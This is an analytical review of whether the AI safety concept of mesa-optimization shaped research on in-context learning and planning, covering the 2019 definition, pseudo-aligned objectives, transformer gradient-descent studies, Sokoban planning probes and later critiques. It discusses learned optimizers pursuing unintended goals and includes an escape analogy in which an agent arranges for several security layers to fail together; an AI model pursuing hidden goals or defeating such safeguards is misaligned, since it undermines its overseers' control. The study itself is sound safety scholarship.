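# Did the concept of mesa-optimization help empirical research on in-context learning and planning?

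## What a mesa-optimizer is and what the concept said about trained networks

Mesa-optimization is a term from AI safety research for when a trained machine learning model runs an optimization process of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a theoretical paper without experiments. They worried that such a model might optimize for the wrong thing. The term is still in use, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, explains it in the 2019 sense.

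Researchers disagree about whether the concept of mesa-optimization helped them understand how trained networks work. Some say it led researchers to ask questions that experiments could then answer, above all whether transformers (the architecture behind current language models) learn from their prompts by an internal form of gradient descent, and whether networks plan. Others say the definition is too idealized to fit real networks, or that researchers would have run the same experiments without the concept.

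### The definition

Engineers train a neural network by choosing a numerical measure of success and running a procedure, usually gradient descent, that adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve that measure. Hubinger and colleagues call the procedure the base optimizer and the measure the base objective. The algorithm the trained network ends up with could be a set of rules of thumb, or it could be another optimizer, in which case they call the network a mesa-optimizer. They took *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*. A meta-optimizer sits a level above the base optimizer and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer sits a level below and is produced by it.

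In the paper, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system.

*Internal search* is search that the model performs while it runs, not the search that gradient descent carried out during training. A network is searching if it works out where several routes lead and takes the best one, but not if it turns left whenever there is a wall on the right, even if it gets to the same place.

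The *space of options* can contain almost anything, including outputs, policies, plans and strategies. The paper's two standard examples of optimizers are learning algorithms, which search over parameters, and planning algorithms, which search over plans. These examples correspond to the two lines of experiment that people later connected with the concept. A network that runs a learning algorithm on its prompt would be a mesa-optimizer of the first kind, and a network that looks ahead before it acts would be one of the second kind.

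An *explicitly represented objective* is a quantity somewhere in the computation that represents how good a candidate is and that the search uses. The authors call it the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies it, so it is whatever scoring rule happened to produce good results in training. Because training evaluates a model by its outputs, the mesa-objective only has to agree with the base objective on the training data. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two objectives match.

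Researchers had already built such systems deliberately by 2019. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a game-playing agent with a tree search built into its network, and suggest that a sufficiently expressive network could learn something similar without having it built in. They also clarify that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running an optimization algorithm, not a separate agent that emerges inside it.

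The definition concerns what goes on inside a system, so behaviour cannot show whether the system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm and searches nothing. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap. An observer could infer from the cap's behaviour that its objective is to behave like a bottle cap, but would learn nothing by doing so.

The paper's maze example shows why the internals might matter in practice. Researchers train an agent to reach doors in mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so an objective that gave 1 for reaching something red would earn the same rewards, and the training data cannot distinguish the two. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may navigate capably to a red object. The authors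 call a mesa-optimizer that pursues the red object pseudo-aligned.

Even that failure would not prove that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. It might search over routes and score them by whether they end at something red, or it might have a set of reflexes that turn it toward red pixels. Both kinds of agent could take the same path, so researchers would have to examine the network's internal computations to tell them apart.

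### What the word replaced

The idea predates the term "mesa-optimizer". *Optimization daemons*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, described how heavily optimizing a system can turn the system itself into an optimizer. The LessWrong Wiki page of the same name dates the article to about 2016. The Arbital article's main example was natural selection, which optimized organisms for reproduction and in one case produced brains that pursue their own goals. It also described a scenario in which an AI is "suddenly taken over by an erupting daemon".

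Hubinger and colleagues considered this framework potentially misleading, partly because of its anthropomorphic overtones, and hoped to replace it. They kept the comparison with evolution but warned that it would not survive close scrutiny. Their terms allowed claims about a network's parameters that somebody might one day check, such as "this network searches over options with an internal objective," while "erupting daemon" described a scenario. Some claims in the older vocabulary were checkable too. Arbital suggested that three-layer networks without recurrence and with under a trillion neurons would probably never produce a daemon, however hard anyone optimized them.

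### Conditions for and against

The most useful part of the 2019 paper for empirical research is its list of conditions that should make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. Four of these conditions are specific enough for experiments to provide evidence about them.

- Diverse tasks favour mesa-optimizers. If most situations are new, ready-made responses run out, and a model that can work out a good action on the spot has the advantage. Tic-tac-toe is the opposite case, since a few simple rules play it perfectly.
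- Pressure toward short descriptions favours them too. A turn-by-turn route through a long maze takes many bits to write down, while a general path-finding procedure takes few. A training process with a strong enough bias toward simplicity might therefore produce a maze-solving search even if it only ever saw one maze.
- Memory across steps helps, because a model that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. The authors had recurrent networks in mind, which pass activations from one time step to the next.
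- Limits on running time work against mesa-optimizers. If computation at run time is expensive, it pays to do the optimizing during training and leave the model with quick heuristics.

The paper adds that larger models should be more likely to contain mesa-optimizers, and that search built in by hand should reduce the need for learned search. It also remarks that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

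Whether a mesa-optimizer arises also depends on what the paper calls reachability, which is whether gradient descent can get to it. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, and half of a search algorithm may be useless. A mesa-optimizer could therefore be the best solution available and still never arise, because every path to it runs through worse models. This makes the list hard to refute. An experimenter who trained a network on diverse tasks and found no search could blame reachability or too little diversity, and the paper sets no threshold for either.

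### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues stated the argument from diversity mathematically. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so ten bits single out one candidate in 1,024. Training supplies *P* bits in total, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy.

There are two ways to spend the bits. Training can build a model that performs *x* bits of optimization for itself each time it runs, which costs *f(x)* bits. The remaining *P − f(x)* bits go into tuning ready-made responses. Tuning for one situation does nothing for another, so each situation gets only an *N*th of that remainder. The *x* bits of run-time optimization, on the other hand, are available in full wherever the model finds itself. If training settles on the value of *x* that gives each situation the most optimization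 in total, then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0.$$

The paper does not specify *f*. For example, if *P* = 100 and *f(x)* = *x*², each further bit of run-time optimization uses more of the budget than the one before. The derivative of the bracket is 1 − 2*x*/*N*, which is zero at *x* = *N*/2. The budget limits *x* to at most 10, where *x*² uses up all 100 bits.

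| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Best run-time optimization (*x**) | Bits per situation from tuning | Total per situation | Total if *x* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Run-time optimization adds only half a bit to a total of 50 bits when there are two kinds of situation, so it is hardly worth building. With twenty kinds, the whole budget goes into run-time optimization, which doubles the total.

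The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and its result depends mainly on one of them. They assume *f(x)* is roughly independent of *N*, reasoning that search is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. If *f(x)* instead grew in proportion to *N*, say as *N* times *x*², the best *x* would be half a bit in all three rows, and diversity would make no difference. So the model largely assumes the value of general-purpose search rather than deriving it.

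The formula also doesn't fully match the definition, because it measures how far a model narrows down its options at run time but not how the model does so. A network that recognized its situation and looked up a suitable response would score the same as one that searched with an explicit objective. An experiment could therefore confirm that varied training produces adaptation at run time without finding any mesa-optimizers.

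### The authors' own warning

Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimization would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so anyone who wanted to produce it sooner would probably have to build an artificial set-up. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, because there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer and researchers could see little of what happens inside neural networks.

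The warning is right, because the paper's one-sentence definition doesn't settle how many candidates a network must compare before the comparison counts as search, or when a pattern of activations represents an objective rather than merely correlating with one. In a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define and described the paper's definition as a "very mechanistic" one among several options. A footnote in the paper goes further and leaves it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, which was the authors' original concern.

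Without a formal definition of a mesa-optimizer, nobody can prove what looks like the paper's most rigorous claim, the conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The conjecture goes back to Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, who put it in terms of daemons and admitted that the first difficulty was "understanding what we are talking about". Christiano expected work on the problem to produce better concepts and didn't think it had to wait for them. That is a fair defence of a vague term, provided the work does eventually produce better concepts.

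### Terms and methods from machine learning

A *forward pass* is one run of a network from input to output. The network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer transforms them in turn while the parameters stay fixed. A transformer language model makes one forward pass for each word or word-piece it writes. Its number of layers caps how many steps of computation can follow one another within a pass. Such a limit on running time should discourage mesa-optimizers. In each new pass, the model can read what it has already written, which gives it some of the memory that should encourage them.

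*In-context learning* is when a model improves at a task by using examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a common example, in which a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations and the model translates a new one. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) described the mechanisms inside the network as still largely unknown.

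The idea that varied training can produce a network that learns as it runs was in print before the term "mesa-optimizer". The 2019 mesa-optimization paper discussed *meta-learning*, which means training a model on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. It cited two experiments from 2016 in which other groups reported that networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, had acquired learning procedures of their own. It described this research as the closest of any to producing mesa-optimizers. The paper could not have predicted in-context learning under that name, which *Nested Learning* (2025) traces to the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues on the language model GPT-3. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) also connects the two subjects, treating learning from examples in a prompt as one part of a wider family of meta-learned abilities.

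A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. The method comes from language research. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers trained small classifiers to recover things like parts of speech from a network's intermediate layers. If a probe succeeds on inputs it did not see in training, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

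Researchers can address that last point with a *causal intervention*, in which they edit the network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. In activation patching, a common version, they run the network on two different inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other and measure the effect on the output. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from the methodological literature that patching shows a causal contribution under one particular set-up but does not fully explain the algorithm. Patching also relies on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Two that *Position* (2026) lists, based on an audit of interpretability papers, are that the patched components account for every causal route to the behaviour and that the edit does not activate a dormant parallel route.

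Researchers might use a probe to find a represented sequence of future moves, and an intervention to show that the network acts on it. That would establish that the network has a plan, but not that it generated several candidate plans and scored them, which the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires.

### How to judge whether the concept was fruitful

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn listed fruitfulness as one of five characteristics of a good theory. By this he meant that the theory reveals new phenomena or previously unnoticed relations among known ones. A fruitful concept in machine learning would similarly lead to new results or tools, such as a measured mechanism or a working network design.

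In a 2024 book on fruitfulness, Chris Haufe puts problems ahead of results. According to the summary in Schindler and Duerr's *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness* (2025), he thinks a fruitful idea unexpectedly produces whole families of solvable problems. They object that he says little about what makes a problem solvable, and the objection has some force here because nobody can say exactly what an optimizer is. But his emphasis on problems is a good reason to ask whether the concept of mesa-optimization led people to questions they would not otherwise have asked. Nobody can rerun the years since 2019 without the concept, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether experimenters cite it as their reason for looking, and whether others asked the same questions at about the same time without it.

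The concept should also make claims that could turn out to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes two versions of this demand. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. Imre Lakatos let a research programme survive failed predictions as long as it kept making novel ones and some of them came true. A prediction is novel in this sense if it does not already follow from rival programmes or conventional wisdom. The claim about diverse tasks has trouble meeting this standard, because meta-learning researchers were already training networks on varied tasks in 2016 to get learning at run time.

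According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Rudolf Carnap, Carnap held that an exact concept that replaces a vague one should be more exact and more fruitful than the old one, and that both are matters of degree. "Mesa-optimizer" is clearly an improvement on "daemon" by these criteria, but it is much less clear that it improves on "meta-learning" and "planning", which machine learning researchers already had.

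A result can be labeled mesa-optimization without depending on the concept. Philosophers who ask which parts of a successful theory deserve belief separate the parts its success depended on from the rest, and the same can be done for mesa-optimization. The concept's distinctive ideas are internal search, an explicit objective, and the possibility that this objective differs from the one used in training. A finding that a network adapts to its prompt requires none of these. A finding that a network lowers an identifiable error function, step by step, within a forward pass draws on the first two. Only the discovery of an internal objective that conflicts with the training objective would require all three.

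## The case that the vocabulary opened new research questions

The best argument for the concept is that it turned a vague fear about hidden goals into two questions about mechanism. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) is built around them: under what circumstances will a trained model be an optimizer, and if it is one, what will its objective be? Answering the first requires looking for an optimization process inside a network, and answering the second requires finding the quantity that the process improves. The paper also describes a method for determining whether a system performs optimization, what it optimizes for and what information it takes into account. That method did not yet exist in 2019, but interpretability researchers could work from the description.

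The paper also distinguished mesa-optimization from meta-learning, which are easy to confuse. In meta-learning, the experimenter sets learning as the task. A mesa-optimizer can arise on any task if optimizing helps the network do what it was trained for. For example, a model trained only to predict text might develop a learning algorithm that nobody intended. Whether that happens is a separate question from whether a network can learn to learn when trained to.

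### How three papers used the concept

The clearest example of the term's influence is *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023). They trained transformers to predict the next element of synthetic number sequences, and hypothesized that the models learn to run a gradient-based optimization algorithm in their forward pass. They call this the mesa-optimization hypothesis and credit the term to Hubinger and colleagues. They adopted it to distinguish the process a network learns from the base optimization, which the experimenters control.

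The distinction is useful here because the hypothesis involves two minimizations. During training, gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its average prediction error over many sequences. Inside the network, a second process supposedly fits a small linear model, Φ, to the one sequence the network is reading. It does so by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2,$$

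where $s_{t'}$ is the observation at position $t'$ and $t$ is the current position. If the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, the sum comes to 2.5(2 − Φ)². It is smallest at Φ = 2, so the prediction for the next number is 8. Φ is not one of the network's trained parameters. If it exists at all, it exists in the activations, and the network builds a new one for each sequence.

Von Oswald and colleagues call $L_t$ the mesa-objective, and it is a very explicit answer to the second question posed in 2019. It also helped them decide what to look for inside the network. The second process fits Φ to pairs of neighbouring observations, so the early layers should learn to put such pairs together. Using linear probes, they found that the early layers did this.

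Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, set out to verify the hypothesis mathematically. They asked when mesa-optimization algorithms emerge in transformers trained to predict the next element, and what limits those algorithms' capability. The first question narrows the one Hubinger and colleagues asked in 2019 to one architecture and one kind of training, which made it specific enough to prove results about. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to implement one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but not in general. Hubinger and colleagues had also asked what a mesa-optimizer would aim at. Zheng and colleagues had already specified the objective, so their second question was instead about how well the resulting algorithm predicts.

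The original worry does appear in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The paper's introduction describes mesa-optimizers as AIs that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and warns that they may internalize goals other than the training objective. It argues that understanding how networks plan and represent objectives could help people detect, prevent or correct goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

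Their measurements reflect this concern. They looked for search as well as for a plan, and defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They trained a probe to find where the network represents each plan's value, but the probe failed.

One research group used the concept to name its central hypothesis, another got from it a claim to prove, and a third got a reason to examine the internals of a game-playing network. The case would be strong if these were the only relevant papers.

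### Learned learning algorithms before and without the term

One objection is that researchers were already asking these questions. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) provides some evidence for this, because it cites three papers from 2016 on learned learning algorithms.

Hubinger and colleagues cite *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, by Andrychowicz and colleagues, both as an example of meta-optimization, which tunes gradient descent itself, and as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang and colleagues found that their network coped with extremely varied environments without retraining, and concluded that it must be running a learning procedure of its own. Duan and colleagues described their version of the idea in the title *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*,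 where the slow learning is the training and the fast learning is what the trained network does when it runs.

Wang and colleagues drew most of the distinction between a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer three years before Hubinger and colleagues, who added the possibility that the mesa-optimizer optimizes for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues also required evidence from inside the network, so Wang and colleagues' inference from behaviour would not satisfy their definition.

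Work on transformers followed a similar course. In *What can transformers learn in-context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained transformers on examples of simple functions and found that on linear ones the models predicted about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. That November, Akyürek and colleagues published *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, which *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes as showing that transformers trained on linear regression can emulate gradient descent and ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. Neither paper's abstract mentions mesa-optimization, but Akyürek and colleagues' title is the sort of question that the concept supposedly opened up.

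Von Oswald and a partly different group of co-authors followed in December 2022 with *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. They hypothesized that transformers trained on next-element prediction learn in context by gradient-based optimization of an "inner loss" constructed from the data in the prompt. With "mesa-objective" in place of "inner loss", this is very nearly the hypothesis of 2023. They called the trained transformers mesa-optimizers in the abstract, but stated the hypothesis itself in terms of gradient descent and described the networks as "meta-learning a learning algorithm". They also acknowledged that related work had already provided comprehensive empirical evidence of learning by gradient descent in transformers, and presented their own contribution as a check on the mechanism.

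In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues trace the study of learning in transformers to earlier work on recurrent networks, and describe their first theorem as an immediate extension of the main result from 2022.

The best point in the concept's favour is a change in training between the two papers. The regression experiments of 2022 trained transformers explicitly to learn from examples, and von Oswald and colleagues later described in-context learning under those conditions as "forced" by the training. In 2023 they trained models only to predict what came next, and asked whether a learning algorithm would appear anyway. That is the step from meta-learning to mesa-optimization. Their introduction suggests they took it because language models learn this way and people first noticed in-context learning in language models, rather than because of the 2019 distinction. The concept fits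 the new experiment very well, but anyone who wanted to explain GPT-3 would have had reason to run it.

### Planning research and the June 2019 paper

The dates are even less favourable to this case in research on planning. Guez, Mirza and colleagues posted *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* in January 2019, five months before Hubinger and colleagues' paper, dated 11 June, so the concept cannot have prompted the study. "Model-free" means that the agent is given neither an explicit model of how its environment works nor an algorithm for planning with one.

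The question was also nearly the same. Earlier researchers had built networks whose structure mirrored a planning algorithm, such as tree search. Guez and colleagues asked whether planning could arise in a network without such a structure. Hubinger and colleagues raised the same possibility when they discussed TreeQN, but by then Guez and colleagues had already trained a generic network that did much better on Sokoban than a model closely related to TreeQN. Their paper cites work from the 1990s for the idea that general recurrent networks could learn to plan.

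The two papers disagree about what would count as an answer. Guez and colleagues took what they call a "behaviourist approach", looking for three abilities a planner should have: generalizing across a huge number of situations, learning from relatively little data and performing better with extra thinking time. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Such a network might well fail to qualify as an optimizer under the 2019 definition, because only the internal algorithm matters. A defender of the concept could therefore say that reinforcement learning researchers had the question but were content with behavioural answers, and that the safety researchers led people to study the network's internals.

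Other researchers examined an agent's internals without invoking the concept, which weakens this defence. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of Sokoban agent. They began from the possibility that its planning-like behaviour might come from some mechanism other than planning. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted. Those requirements come close to the 2019 definition, but Bush and colleagues relate them to definitions from model-based reinforcement learning and to how neuroscientists understand planning, and they do not cite the 2019 paper.

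A missing citation is weak evidence of independence, though. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both Sokoban interpretability papers. David Krueger, another author of the Bush and colleagues paper, also co-wrote one of the main papers on goal misgeneralization, and a fellowship in AI existential safety supported a third author. All three very probably knew the term. Still, their paper shows that researchers could justify the study to a machine learning audience without using it.

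### Sorting the papers

| Use of the concept | Papers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Built a hypothesis or theorem on it | von Oswald and colleagues (2023), Zheng and colleagues | The name, and the separation of two levels of optimization. The 2022 paper had most of the content |
| Cited it as motivation | Taufeeque and colleagues | Part of the reason for caring what objective the network represents |
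| Gave it no evident role | Guez and colleagues, Garg and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues, Bush and colleagues | Nothing that the authors state |

"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" (von Oswald et al., 2022) belongs somewhere between the first row and the last, because it uses the term "mesa-optimization" to describe its result but did not need the term for its hypothesis.

The order of publication matters more than the number of papers in each row. In both fields, the studies that established the question came first and are in the bottom row. The papers that rely on the concept came later, when research was already under way. This order rules out the strong version of the claim, that nobody would have asked these questions without the concept. It doesn't prove that the concept had no influence, since people can absorb an idea from conversation or blog posts and never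 cite it.

### How the word came to mean in-context gradient descent

After von Oswald and colleagues used "mesa-optimization" for a specific hypothesis about transformers, other machine learning researchers began to use the term for that hypothesis alone. Zheng and colleagues already used it this way in 2024, describing mesa-optimization as a popular hypothesis that transformers "learn some algorithms" during training. They cite many linear regression studies by other groups as evidence for it, then turn to rival explanations of in-context learning, such as that the model performs inference over an implicit topic model. Their paper treats mesa-optimization as one of several competing explanations of in-context learning, whereas in 2019 the term meant something that might happen in any trained model.

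By 2025 researchers using the vocabulary had largely stopped discussing the objective. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, cite the 2019 paper for what they call "so-called mesa-learning", in which researchers interpret trained models as performing optimization at inference time. They don't discuss the possibility that this optimization has the wrong target, nor do they need to in a study of how transformers classify points on a sphere.

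In *MesaNet* (2025), "Mesa" is the name of a network layer that solves a regression problem over the sequence it reads. The results tables list scores on common-sense and reading tests in rows labelled "Mesa" and "Hawk-Mesa". *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) cites MesaNet and the 2023 paper alongside architectures such as Titans, which memorize their input as they run. Someone who first encountered the word in this literature would have no reason to associate it with AI safety.

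Many researchers describe the same phenomenon in other words. Dherin and colleagues group the papers by Garg, Akyürek and von Oswald under "meta-optimization or implicit gradient descent". *When Context Sticks* (2026), a study of what happens when the examples in a prompt change partway through, treats the transformer as a "learned inner-loop optimizer" and describes work by Dai and colleagues in which a language model acts as a "meta-optimizer". Hubinger and colleagues had reserved that term for something a level *above* the base optimizer, so by their definitions Dai and colleagues chose the opposite word for the same thing. There is little sign that this caused confusion, as it should have if the field had depended on the distinction between meta and mesa.

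Some safety researchers have narrowed the term mesa-optimization to models that become internal optimizers with objectives that diverge from the training goals. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, defines it this way, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe it similarly in their discussion of related work. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately left open whether the objectives diverge. Under their definition, a model that searches for exactly what its developers trained it to find is still a mesa-optimizer. They treat divergence as a separate problem, which they call inner alignment.

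As a result, the two communities now often use the same word for cases that barely overlap. The internal objective in the in-context learning papers is usually a prediction error that helps the model do what it was trained to do, whereas in the safety papers it conflicts with the training objective by definition.

### Whether a borrowed word can still connect two fields

A defender could accept all of this and reply that a concept can be useful to a line of research it didn't start. If two groups work on related problems but don't read each other's papers, a shared term can help them find each other's results.

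This argument has some merit. When Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization", they had theoretical arguments, an analogy with evolution and a few suggestive experiments on recurrent networks. Safety researchers can now point to small transformers in which an identifiable error function falls during the forward pass. This evidence bears directly on whether ordinary training can produce an optimizer that nobody designed. Without the shared term, fewer safety researchers might have come across the papers on linear regression.

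But the term "mesa-optimization" can also suggest a connection that the evidence doesn't support. Pierucci and colleagues set out the 2019 argument about divergent objectives, then cite papers on in-context learning as further development of the hypothesis. Those papers are relevant to the claim that networks can optimize internally, but the objective they study, squared error on a sequence of numbers, is harmless. They give no support to the claim the governance proposal needs, that networks acquire goals their developers didn't intend.

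Little apart from terminology seems to have passed from the safety paper to the in-context learning papers. Zheng and colleagues asked when mesa-optimizers emerge, which was an ideal opportunity to test the 2019 list of favourable conditions, such as diverse tasks. They found a sufficient condition, mainly that certain averages involving the coordinates of the first element are zero, as they are when the coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. They also proved that a mesa-optimizer can emerge without this condition if the network's parameters are restricted to a particular structure. These precise results came from working through the equations of training, and nothing on the 2019 list would have led anyone to them.

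The reply works better for Sokoban. Reinforcement learning researchers had built a network that behaved like a planner, and safety researchers had a reason to care what goal such a network was planning toward. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of this kind with that question in mind, and released it in the hope that others would use it to work out how to identify a model's goal. Guez and colleagues had not been interested in that question, and Bush and colleagues concentrated on whether the agent plans at all.

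Even here, the concept deserves only part of the credit. Taufeeque and colleagues also cite the 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization, which would have been reason enough to worry about a network's goals. Only the concept of a mesa-optimizer adds that the network represents the goal internally and uses it to choose among candidates. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for this with a value probe and did not find it.

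## The case that the definition is too idealized for trained networks

A probe may fail to find a network's objective because the probe is too crude or because the network has no such objective. Critics of the 2019 definition would favor the second explanation. Most of them shared Hubinger and colleagues' worry about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but they doubted that training would often produce a search procedure with a separate, readable scoring rule. If they are right, researchers who took the definition literally were looking for something that trained networks rarely contain.

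### Whether humans are mesa-optimizers

Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), objected that the definition seems to exclude humans, who were supposed to be the standard example. Barnett argued that a person making a decision considers at most three or four alternatives, that the heuristics that bring those few to mind do most of the selecting, and that there is little reason to think the brain then scores them against an explicit objective. Barnett took "explicit" to mean that somebody could easily extract the objective, and predicted that extracting a coherent one from a human brain would be very difficult.

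The other objection concerned a much simpler system. Barnett had proposed a test environment called Chests and Keys, where heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. A small network could do this with two rules: move toward the nearest key in sight, or follow the wall if there is none. The agent would look as if it wanted keys, but it would never compare routes. The only selection would happen at the end, when the network picks the action with the highest output. Training would then have produced an agent that had the wrong goal but was not a mesa-optimizer.

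Barnett therefore preferred the term "malign generalization", which means that a trained system behaves so badly in use that its designers would rather it had failed completely. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed, and in the comments on Barnett's post he distinguished three versions of the worry. The first and most general is that a system generalizes in some harmful way. The second is that it acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the training objective, whatever goes on inside it. The third and most specific is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and objective. Shah worried about the second and thought that the 2019 paper had led most readers to worry about the third.

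Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied in the same discussion by splitting the concept into two claims. The first is that optimization is a good description of how agents work, which Mikulik was happy to drop. The second is that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it, and Mikulik held that humans are not a counterexample to this. Mikulik also admitted to using "mesa-optimizer" for Shah's middle level, though this was "strictly" wrong. But Mikulik thought that talking only about malign generalization was too limiting, because the phrase doesn't refer to goals. Mikulik expected that solutions would probably come from a specific theory of how agents work, with its assumptions spelled out, even if mesa-optimization turned out to be the wrong theory. More than a year after writing an introductory post on the subject, Mikulik still recommended it, partly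 because it plays down the mechanism of optimization.

Mikulik's concession is a problem for the view that the concept led to new experiments. The in-context learning papers borrowed the ideas of an internal optimization process and an explicit objective, which are roughly what Mikulik was willing to drop, and made almost no use of the claim Mikulik wanted to keep. Still, a definition can be a poor guide to which AI systems are dangerous and a good description of something to look for in a small transformer. Barnett's objections count much more against using the definition to identify dangerous systems than against using it to guide experiments.

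In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that researchers who believe networks have explicit objectives will build tools to extract them, and that these tools will work poorly if networks have none. The failed value probe in the Sokoban study fits this view, although a probe can fail for many reasons.

Another commenter defended the concept with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing except escaping. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans to. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on an escape for the other hour. Bob's psychology is much closer to Carol's, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice. If each of five layers of security fails one time in ten, Carol gets out about once in 100,000 times, whereas Alice and Bob will arrange for all five to fail at once. So the important question is whether explicit optimization explains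 an appreciable part of what a system does.

This is a good answer to the objection about humans, who do sometimes sit down and compare options. It also fits the 2019 paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues described human behaviour as a product of both heuristics and goal-directed optimization. It doesn't help with the key-collecting network, which never searches. But that network is harmless, and when a commenter asked for a realistic example of a dangerous system without internal search, Barnett didn't yet have one. The post *Malign generalization without internal search* followed in January 2020. Later experiments on goal misgeneralization mostly took the approach Barnett and Shah had recommended, identifying the failure by what an agent does.

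### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, written in response to the 2019 paper, raises a different objection. It divides optimization into two clusters and argues that the 2019 paper's definition covers only one of them.

*Selection* means constructing candidates, evaluating each one and keeping the best. Bad candidates only waste time, because only the final choice takes effect. *Control* means steering. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies one path, gets partial feedback along the way and can't undo a turn. An observer can measure how well a selection process did by comparing its output with a random candidate. The missile has no list of candidates, so to make a similar comparison the observer has to decide which other flights were possible.

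Demski's examples show how much the definition leaves out:

| System | Corrects itself using feedback | Represents a target explicitly | Compares candidates | Optimizer under the 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Plant | Yes | Apparently not | No | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

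The missile is the hardest case for the definition. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and work out how to reach it, but if it uses a formula to do this, it isn't searching and has no mesa-objective. The chess program qualifies because it steers by selection, and can try thousands of moves internally before making one that counts in the real game. Demski thought that systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage, and that a network could be severely misaligned if it steered powerfully toward a bad outcome without any search.

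Mikulik answered this kind of objection in a separate exchange. Any description of a system as an agent with an objective will fail somewhere. If somebody says only that a system *looks* as if it optimizes for something, nobody can tell when that description will fail. If the system uses an internal evaluation to make its decisions, the description should fail where that evaluation isn't properly connected to the rest of the system. Mikulik concluded that researchers should not discard assumptions about internal structure before showing that they are unhelpful. This seems right as a point about method, but it also supports looking inside controllers. A thermostat does no search, yet it has an internal set point that somebody could find and change.

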